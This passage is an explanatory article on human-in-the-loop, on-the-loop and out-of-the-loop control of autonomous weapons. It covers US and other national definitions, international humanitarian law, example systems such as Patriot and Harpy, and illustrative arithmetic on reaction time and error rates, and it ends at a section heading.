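# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop control of weapons, and the case of Denmark

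## What do in, on and out of the loop mean?

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop are labels for how much control a person keeps over a weapon that can find and attack targets. They are used in the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but still disagree about how to define them. In Denmark, a 2017 report from the University of Copenhagen used the same three labels.

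### One attack, told three times

Suppose an air base has a radar, a battery of short-range missiles and an officer at a console. One night the radar picks up a small object flying towards the fuel depot.

In one version of the story, the software classifies the object as a hostile drone, marks it on the screen and recommends firing a missile. The system does not launch the missile until the officer orders it to fire at that object. If she hesitates, or thinks the object is a lost private aircraft, there is no attack.

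Now suppose she switched the battery to an automatic mode at the start of her watch. The software classifies the object, selects it as a target and fires when it comes within range. She sees the same screen as before and can press a button to break off the engagement, but if she hesitates, the missile launches.

Finally, suppose the battery has no such button, or the link between console and launcher has failed. The software then does everything, and her last decision was to activate the battery, perhaps hours before the object took off.

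The radar, the missile and the drone are the same in all three cases, but the human's role differs, and so does what happens if the human does nothing. A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks a target only after a human has authorised that attack (older Danish and NATO texts use "man-in-the-loop"). It has a human on the loop if it selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no human approval, supervision or power to intervene.

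An officer is in the loop only if she authorises the particular attack, so a general permission to shoot down hostile drones tonight is not enough. Someone who watches a screen but has no working way to stop the weapon is out of the loop. People still build an out-of-the-loop weapon, set its limits and switch it on. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, Just Security, July 2026) gives a recent example, the Russian V2U, which is a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and dives onto what it finds). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly pick and hit targets with no link to an operator.

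### The loop and the steps of an attack

"Loop" is a term from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. These steps form a loop because each action changes the next measurement. A weapon that searches for targets runs through a similar cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot complete the cycle until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon completes the cycle by itself, but a person supervises it and can interrupt it.

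For an attack it helps to cut the cycle more finely. There are six steps, here with the air base as the example:

1. Find: the radar detects an object.
2. Identify: a person or the software works out what the object is and whose it is.
3. Track: the sensors follow it and predict its path.
4. Select: a person or the software picks out this object as the one to attack.
5. Engage: the battery fires, and the missile homes in and detonates.
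6. Assess: a person or the software checks the result, and the cycle starts again if the object is still flying.

Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Just Security shortens it to identifying, tracking and engaging, while US forces have long taught it as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on two of the steps, select and engage. A machine can do much of the other work without the weapon being classed as autonomous. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists tasks that weapons already performed by themselves by then, among them cueing targets to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, homing in and choosing the moment of detonation. A missile that steers itself onto a ship does part of the engaging, but there is still a human in the loop if a sailor chose the ship and ordered the launch.

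### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary is older than the debate about weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. Pedelty divided control systems into those that contained a human in the loop and closed-loop systems that did not, with no category in between. Engineers filled that gap with supervisory control, an idea developed mainly by Thomas Sheridan of MIT. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, monitors a computer that runs the inner loop, and steps in when something goes wrong. This is close to what people now mean by a human on the loop.

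The three-part scheme for weapons owes its wide use to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a report of 19 November 2012 that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report defines in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" to mean any out-of-the-loop weapon, as well as any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent.

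Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not use the "loop" terms. A commentary from the think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in the Department's policy and that the Directive neither required one nor banned autonomous weapons. The current edition, issued after the commentary, does not use the phrase either.

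American officials use the term anyway, and it has since appeared in a revision of US targeting doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran in June 2026, describes the unpublished revision, which is from April and which Bloomberg's reporters had read. It contrasts "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Initiating an action is not quite the same as authorising an attack, so the wording shifts even here. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department to stop using the loop as a yardstick, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it.

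### The Pentagon's categories

The current edition of the Directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon system.

That definition covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can both pick out a target and attack it "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that the designers have given a means for operators to intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch and Just Security have each matched parts of the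 two vocabularies, with this result:

| Level of control | Who selects the target | If the human does nothing | Nearest category in the Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human, or a machine whose choice a human must approve | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, and no human can stop it | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

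The two sets of terms do not match exactly. The Department's term "autonomous" includes operator-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) observed when it compared the texts. The Department therefore has no separate name for the remaining autonomous weapons, those with the human out of the loop. One person may use "autonomous weapon" to include supervised systems while another excludes them.

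The semi-autonomous category, which depends on who selected the target, is also loosely defined. The Department defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks; "any tank of this model" is too broad. Within the chosen formation, though, the munition may determine which tank it hits. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock onto a target only after launch, provided crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. With these missiles, the human in the loop authorises the attack but cannot call it back.

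The Directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. It requires weapons in every category it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon's category determines whether it needs extra approval from senior officials.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the order to 5 June and thinks it could signal a major change of policy. Tan still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline was 3 September, but no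 revised text seems to have come out by early October 2026, so the January 2023 definitions are probably still in force.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

"Autonomous" can describe a machine's relation to a human or the machine's complexity, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing the two. Scharre and Horowitz separate them, and the loop describes the first. On the scale of complexity, an automatic device responds to its surroundings in a simple, mechanical way, as a trip wire does. An automated one follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some writers keep "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour directly by reading the code. These grades have no sharp borders, and people disagree about where a given system belongs.

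It is tempting to assume that the cleverer the machine, the further out of the loop the human must be. Three weapons show otherwise.

A land mine is a very simple weapon that works automatically, with the human out of the loop. Once someone has laid and armed it, a footstep closes a switch and the mine detonates.

A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, is a radar-guided cannon that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. It is automated because its computer applies set rules to the speed and course of what the radar detects. In automatic mode, it selects targets and fires while the crew can stop it, so the human is on the loop. The crew can also set it to hold fire until someone gives the order, which puts a human in the loop even though the gun and computer are the same. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with a supervised,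 on-the-loop mode for attacks that come too fast for a human to respond.

A remotely flown drone may have the most advanced software of the three. The drones that Scharre and Horowitz described in 2015 had relatively little automation, and a person controlled any use of their weapons at all times. Suppose an air force adds image recognition software, trained on thousands of pictures, that finds vehicles and proposes them as targets. The drone is now much more complex, but if a pilot must still approve each shot, a human is still in the loop. From the mine to the gun to this drone, the machines become more sophisticated and human control becomes tighter.

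Scharre and Horowitz also ask which task the machine performs. A mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch with no human in the loop, but only the mine is a matter for arms control, because of what it does. Calling a weapon autonomous therefore means little without saying which task it performs autonomously. A drone that flies its own route but leaves the choice of target to a pilot is autonomous only in navigation.

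### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, however their weapon is labelled. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It mostly concerns the identifying and selecting steps in the sequence above.

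Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to compare two unlike things in a particular situation, so some officers want a person to make the comparison. DiNapoli quotes the British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, who held that the law expects that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment".

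The principle of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer with a stop button can cancel or suspend the attack after the weapon has chosen its target. If the human is out of the loop, people must do the checks before activating the weapon, or designers must build the checks into it.

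Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. They are not treaty law, and they can be stricter than the law or the technology requires. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for defence against small drones, told reporters that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes him as saying, "[W]e don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". This was a limit on permission, which a government can change without altering the weapon.

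A weapons review takes place before any of this. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Denmark is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever the armed services buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Because the review concerns use, the reviewers need to know how the weapon will be used as well as what it can do. For example, who identifies the target depends on whether a gun fires only on an order or operates in automatic mode.

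## Why can one weapon be given all three labels?

An attack involves several decisions at different times, and the three labels don't specify which decision they apply to. People can therefore agree on every technical fact about a weapon and still label it differently.

### Three weapons that are hard to label

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, makes the same point as DiNapoli, that the label depends on where one draws the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot picks up another aircraft on the fighter's radar, decides that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target again and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it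 if the loop is the missile's guidance.

The pilot is in the loop if the test is who authorised the attack. That answer is weaker if a second aircraft has flown into the same space by the time the missile's radar comes on. The pilot still authorised an attack on one aircraft, but the missile now helps determine which aircraft it hits.

The crew of Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can change the label by changing the mode, as with Phalanx. The operator must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode can only stop launches. Writers with different modes in mind therefore seem to contradict each other. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), an Australian commentary, puts a human in the loop because Patriot cannot engage until someone presses "Confirm". Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons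 systems* (2018) treats Patriot as a system that gives its operator only a short time to veto, and blames this time pressure for Patriot's attacks on allied aircraft in the Iraq war. Anyone who counts guidance could even say that the human is out of the loop, because Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor steers by its own radar in the last seconds.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, is harder to label because its maker has given conflicting accounts of it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes a June 2015 e-mail in which Israel Aerospace Industries claimed to keep a human in the loop for all "target acquisition" and denied that any current system had a loitering mode. Yet the company's promotional text described Harpy as operating autonomously and loitering for many hours while it detects and attacks transmitting radars. A later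 version, Harpy NG, can search an area for up to nine hours, according to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021).

Saxon concludes that the last human decision is to launch Harpy, and that this is not a judgement about a target, which puts the human out of the loop. Nobody has chosen a particular radar at launch, and civilians may since have arrived near the one that Harpy finds. The company's claim might be defensible if "target acquisition" includes choosing the search area and the kinds of radar to attack. But then almost every weapon would have a human in the loop, even a mine, because somebody decided to lay it.

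A label may also describe either what a weapon can do or how people use it. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

### Where official definitions draw the line

Governments have the same trouble when they define an autonomous weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020. Three approaches show how much these definitions can differ.

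In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction", and it kept that requirement in 2017. Such a machine would have to grasp an aim like "keep the enemy off this ridge" and work out how to achieve it. No existing weapon can do this, so under the British definition Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy are only automated. Wyatt objects in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that the definition misses the weapons that states are actually developing. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it "out of step" with international usage.

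Under such a strict definition, Britain could easily say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and was not developing any. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper from 2018, nevertheless lists Britain among the states that were already deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true because the paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after launch.

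The International Committee of the Red Cross also bases its definition on function. It covers any weapon that can independently select and attack targets, however simple the software, so it is close to the Pentagon's definition. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, write that the Pentagon's definition includes Israel's Iron Dome, Harpy, a South Korean sentry gun and arguably land mines. They accept it as a starting point but object that it puts a system that defends against incoming shells in the same category as a munition that searches for targets for hours.

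A function-based definition leaves out weapons for which a human picks each target and software that only proposes targets. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support software by where they fit in the targeting process. An autonomous weapon acts when a force carries out the mission, while decision-support software can contribute in several phases. SIPRI adds that the distinction can blur in practice.

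The Dutch definition depends on whether anyone can still intervene. In March 2016 the Dutch government discussed a working definition from its advisers, which covers weapons that independently select and attack targets with pre-programmed features, and that no human can stop once humans have decided to deploy them. These are out-of-the-loop weapons, so the definition excludes Patriot in automatic mode, which a human can still stop.

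The Dutch government nevertheless held that humans could control such a weapon, because they remain in the "wider loop". This loop covered the human decisions on targets, choice of weapon and planning, including an estimate of collateral damage, as well as the assessment afterwards. A 2015 report by the government's advisers, CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems*, had similarly stressed the human role in decisions leading up to deployment. By this reasoning, Harpy could be both out of the loop and under meaningful human control.

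| Weapon | Autonomous for Britain (2011)? | For the Red Cross? | For the Netherlands (2016)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM, fired at a track the pilot chose | No | No, if the pilot's choice counts as selection | No, for the same reason |
| Patriot in automatic mode | No | Yes | No, because the crew can stop an attack |
| Harpy | No | Yes | Yes, but humans may control it in the wider loop |

The Dutch green party GroenLinks wanted control to be at least "on the loop". In reply, the Dutch government distinguished autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones. It considered the former to be under meaningful human control if used responsibly, and rejected the latter. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that control at the planning stage may be enough for a fixed target that planners know about in advance. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that appear during a mission, and dangerous where civilians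 are present, since nothing restrains the weapon after launch.

The choice of definition also determines what a government would give up under a ban, and a definition as narrow as China's lets it support one while giving up almost nothing. China endorsed a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons in April 2018, but its definition covers only devices that meet several conditions, including that nobody can switch them off once started, that they kill regardless of the circumstances and that they learn in ways beyond human expectations. Wyatt points out that this excludes Phalanx, which has an override, and doubts that any state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate.

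### From labels to quality of control

One way around the problem is to define what the human must contribute rather than what the machine is. The British organisation Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate from 2013 and asked for such control over each individual attack. The idea is that human involvement should be informed, timely and effective.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantial sense. A Patriot operator who presses "Confirm" without knowing what is on the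 screen is therefore in the loop but does not have meaningful control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is popular partly because it is vague enough for governments with different aims to accept, but this vagueness also means it does not yet settle which weapons are permitted. When AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the Dutch government answered that there was no consensus on what the phrase meant. McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* derives a minimum from existing law. International humanitarian law prescribes no particular degree of intervention, but personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they would normally have in that operation.

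Sharkey, who chaired a group of academics concerned with robot arms control, proposed five levels of supervision. The third column matches them to the simple labels.

| Level | The human's part | Simple label | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | In the loop | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
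| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | In the loop | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's choice | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

The scale splits "in the loop" into three levels. Sharkey rejects level 3 because, he argues, automation bias leads operators to accept the computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4 the attack goes ahead by default, which he thinks undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. He also requires the person in charge to be fully aware of the target area, able to react to changes and mentally active in the attack, with time to deliberate and a quick way to call it off. A missile that nobody can recall would fail the last condition after launch, however carefully the pilot chose the target.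 Phalanx in automatic mode would also be unacceptable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the five levels, slightly modified, but doubt that one standard can suit every weapon. They propose if-then rules that set the level of control according to the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. The default is level 1 or 2, and any less human control requires an international agreement for that kind of weapon and use.

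For example, a system that only defends against incoming shells and missiles might operate at level 4. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known military target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough at sea or in a desert with no civilians about. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they are reasons to require level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and space are so tight that one can reliably trace the targeting decision to a person.

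Under these rules, a homing missile that locks onto a target its operator has already chosen counts as level 1, which would cover most uses of the AMRAAM. Harpy, left to search for hours, would not qualify. The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case because in one mode it searches a "kill box", an area the operator marked out, and hits the targets it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode, and they note that even the Royal Air Force had trouble using it. An early version with only this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let a human pick the target with a laser.

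*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, would have allowed level 4 for the defence of sites and vehicles with people in them. The 2021 version allows it only for defence against objects. An automatic gun that protects a manned base from attacking soldiers could therefore pass the 2019 test but not the 2021 one. States would have to settle many such questions, and the CCW decides by consensus.

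The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks that one should first ask what the human is for. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) distinguishes five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and public trust in institutions. Different purposes can require the human in different places. For safety, the human belongs wherever tests show that human involvement reduces errors, and against a salvo of missiles a human at the trigger may only slow the defence down. For responsibility, it may be enough to make someone clearly responsible in advance, even someone far from the console. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to make the final decision before a person is killed. So a battery that shoots at missiles and a drone that shoots at soldiers may need different kinds of control, even if both have a human on the loop.

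*Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) extends this into a taxonomy. According to a summary by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO (2025), a policy should specify the purpose of human involvement, its type and its target (what the policy governs). "A human must be in the loop" omits the purpose and gives little detail about the type or target. The taxonomy does not define how much control is enough, so governments would still have to choose among the purposes when they conflict.

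### The case for three simple labels

There is still a good case for keeping the labels, because they depend on whether an attack goes ahead if the human does nothing and whether anyone can stop it. These are factual questions that a member of parliament can ask, and an engineer can check the answers. It is much harder for an outsider to test whether an operator had full awareness of the target area. The Strategist calls the in-the-loop line "very clear" for drafting a ban, since a weapon either needs someone to press "Confirm" or it does not.

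Simple words also suit public promises. The training card cites the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Just Security argues that democratic oversight of these weapons needs clear definitions that commentators and legislators can share.

But a clear rule can ban more weapons than its supporters want. The Strategist concedes that requiring a human in the loop would outlaw Phalanx and existing anti-ship and anti-tank mines, unless the treaty exempted defensive weapons. With that exemption, negotiators would still have to sort weapons by mission, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini do.

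The other objection is that a person can press a button without exercising much judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of a false sense of security, because putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. The factual questions are also less simple than they look, because the answers depend on which mode Patriot is in and whether the AMRAAM has been launched.

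The training card's remedy is to specify which loop is meant. For Patriot, this requires naming both the mode and the decision, for example "in automatic mode, the human is on the loop for the launch." A reader then knows what happens if the operator hesitates, but not whether the operator had enough time and information to decide well.

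## How does each level change the chain of decision?

Other people have decided most of what the weapon may do before an operator sees a target on her screen. The level of control determines whether a person also decides about that particular target.

### From the mandate to the missile

Suppose a government sends a warship to protect merchant ships in a strait. In some countries this needs parliament's consent. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the German armed forces as a parliamentary army whose armed missions get their legitimacy from a Bundestag mandate. The mandate sets the mission's purpose, and rules of engagement set out what the crew may do to achieve it, for example shoot down missiles and armed drones that threaten the convoy. The captain decides which weapons to switch on, in which mode and over which stretch of sky. An operator watches the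 radar tracks, and the weapon aims and fires.

The mandate may cover a whole strait for months, while the operator deals with one object that came over the horizon within the last minute. Nobody higher up could have chosen that object, because it was not there when they decided.

With a human in the loop, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack the object, unless the rules of engagement reserve that decision for the captain. For example, SAGE, an American air defence network of the late 1950s, turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach an intruder, and the operators then ordered those defences to engage (CNAS, 2021). With a human on the loop, the operator's last choice is whether to override the weapon. With the human out of the loop, the last human choice is the captain's decision to activate the weapon.

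Handing the choice to the weapon also changes the work further up the chain. An operator can apply a loose rule such as "fire only at aircraft that show hostile intent" because she can weigh what she sees, but a weapon needs the rule expressed as numbers for speed, height and heading. Officers and programmers therefore have to interpret the rule before the watch begins, and if they get it wrong, the weapon repeats their mistake on every object that fits those numbers.

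Official rules on these weapons therefore cover more people than the operator. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Verteidigungsministerium legt Leitlinien für Nutzung Künstlicher Intelligenz in autonomen Waffensystemen vor* (2026), German defence ministry guidelines require human control within a responsible chain of command, and people must be able to set and validate the rules of engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and respect the law of war.

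### What silence means

An operator may do nothing because she is unsure, busy with another track, asleep or dead, or because her console has frozen. In all of these cases, a weapon with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack, while one with a human in the loop does not.

Doubt keeps a weapon from firing when the operator is in the loop, because she needs a reason to attack, but when she is on the loop the weapon fires unless she finds a reason to stop it in time. She can veto early on thin evidence and let some hostile drones through, or wait for better evidence and find that the missile has already launched. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a similar problem among air traffic controllers who would step in only for exceptions, and called it the dilemma of management by exception.

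Neither default is always safe. A default of "no attack" protects a lost private pilot, but it does not protect the crew if the object is a missile. The operator also needs to know which default applies, since her screen can look the same in both modes. The U.S. Department of Defense wants interfaces to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will.

With the human out of the loop, people can control the weapon only in advance, by limiting the area, the time and the type of target. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German Bundestag, describes an approach in the CCW talks that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others by target type, area, duration, situation and scale. American policy has moved in the same direction. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2012 Directive required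 weapons to complete engagements within a set time and that the 2023 edition added limits on geographic area and other conditions. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, so one that has no contact with an operator must end the engagement.

A made-up example shows how much such limits can reduce the risk of mistakes. A loitering munition searching for military lorries flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide, so it covers 100 square kilometres an hour. Every 50 square kilometres contains one similar-looking civilian lorry, and the software has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a target. In two hours the munition passes four civilian lorries, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the commander limits the search to 15 minutes, the munition passes half a civilian lorry on average, and the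 chance falls to about 2.5% with the same software. Restricting its targets to ships would remove the lorries from the calculation.

The calculation depends on the commander's estimate of the traffic. If a convoy of refugees turns onto the road after launch, the estimate is wrong and no human can correct it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists three kinds of control that states have discussed: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human-machine interaction during use. A force that takes the human out of the loop gives up that interaction, so it has to compensate through the weapon's settings and the choice of where to use it.

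### Eighty seconds or thirteen

The usual reason for moving a human from in the loop to on the loop is lack of time. A ship's radar cannot see a missile that flies just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. Engineers estimate that distance with the formula

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the curve of the earth and for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.

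The inputs in this example are illustrative. A radar 25 m above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 30 km away (4.12 × (√25 + √5)). A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 100 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 33. If tracking and intercepting the missile take 20 seconds in total, a human has 80 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 13 about the faster one. The same geometry applies to any warship, including Denmark's frigates.

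An operator who has 80 seconds can compare the track with known air traffic and ask the captain, so the ship can keep a human in the loop. If she has 13 seconds, she can only recognise an alarm and press a button, and she must already be looking at the screen.

Several missiles at once make this much harder. Suppose eight arrive together and each decision takes five seconds. She has time to decide on all eight if they are the slower missiles, but on only two if they are the faster ones. If every launch needs her approval, the ship does not fire at the other six. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages all eight and she can check at most two. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts a supervised autonomous weapon from the extra approval of senior officials if it defends a manned base or vessel against time-critical or saturation attacks, such as this one, and selects only objects, not people,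 as targets.

A supervisor doesn't always get the full 13 seconds either. If the weapon fires as soon as it has a firm track, she has only the few seconds that tracking takes. Programmers could make the weapon wait until the last possible moment, which would give her all 13 seconds but leave no time for a second shot if the interceptor misses. A navy can also gain time with better sensors. If the radar is at 100 m, for instance on a helicopter, the radar horizon is about 50 km away, and the human has 36 seconds against the fast missile instead of 13.

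The argument that there is too little time for human approval is strong for missile defence, but it doesn't apply to every weapon. A commander doesn't have to attack a parked lorry within 13 seconds, and when a munition searches for hours, there is time to get an operator's approval if the munition has a working link.

### How many mistakes get through?

A machine that nominates targets will sometimes nominate the wrong object, such as a fishing boat that it has taken for an attack craft. Let *e* be the probability that a nomination is wrong. An operator in the loop approves a wrong nomination with probability *a*, and an operator on the loop vetoes one in time with probability *v*. The probability that a nomination leads to a wrong attack is then:

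- in the loop, *e* × *a*
- on the loop, *e* × (1 − *v*)
- out of the loop, *e*

With invented values of *e* = 5%, *a* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5, the results are 1.5%, 2.5% and 5%. In 1,000 nominations the machine makes 50 mistakes, of which 15 end in an attack with a human in the loop, 25 with a human on the loop and 50 with a human out of the loop.

Having a human in the loop gives fewer wrong attacks than having one on the loop only if the operator approves a smaller share of wrong nominations (*a*) than the supervisor fails to veto (1 − *v*). For example, an operator who approves 70% of wrong nominations allows more wrong attacks than a supervisor who vetoes half of them.

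Workload changes both numbers. As nominations come faster, the operator has less time for each, so *a* rises towards 1 and *v* falls towards 0. All three results then approach *e*:

| Level | Wrong attacks per 1,000 nominations, calm watch (*a* = 0.3, *v* = 0.5) | Busy watch (*a* = 0.8, *v* = 0.1) | Swamped (*a* = 1, *v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| On the loop | 25 | 45 | 50 |
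| Out of the loop | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The table assumes that an overloaded operator in the loop keeps pressing "approve". She might instead let nominations lapse. Then *a* falls towards 0 and the wrong attacks disappear, but so do most of the right ones. An overloaded supervisor on the loop cannot prevent attacks this way, because every nomination she ignores becomes an attack. Experiments and accident reports, rather than arithmetic, are needed to establish which way real operators fail.

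Better software helps less than the formulas suggest, because *v* depends on *e*. Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, describes what specialists call the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Suppose engineers halve *e* to 2.5%, and supervisors, who now see fewer errors, relax until *v* drops from 0.5 to 0.1. With a human on the loop, wrong attacks then fall only from 25 to 22.5 per 1,000.

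Approval also makes the force miss valid targets. Of the 1,000 nominations, 950 are correct. If an operator in the loop rejects 10% of these or approves them too late, and a supervisor on the loop vetoes 2% by mistake, the force misses 95 valid targets with approval, 19 with supervision and none with an out-of-the-loop weapon. Compared with an out-of-the-loop weapon, approval prevents 35 wrong attacks but misses 95 valid targets, or about 2.7 for each wrong attack prevented. Compared with supervision, it prevents 10 more wrong attacks but misses 76 more valid targets, or 7.6 for each.

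Whether that is too much depends on the target. If the valid targets are lorries that the force can attack tomorrow, missing 7.6 of them to spare one fishing boat and its crew seems a small loss. If they are incoming missiles, a single missed one may sink the ship. The same error rates can therefore support human approval for attacks on land and human supervision for missile defence, which roughly matches Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules.

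The model treats mistakes as independent, which understates what a human can contribute. Software that has mistaken one fishing boat for an attack craft will probably do the same with the next boat of that type. A supervisor who misses the first error may recognise the pattern by the third and switch the weapon off. An out-of-the-loop weapon keeps attacking until it reaches its limits or runs out of ammunition.

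### When the data link fails

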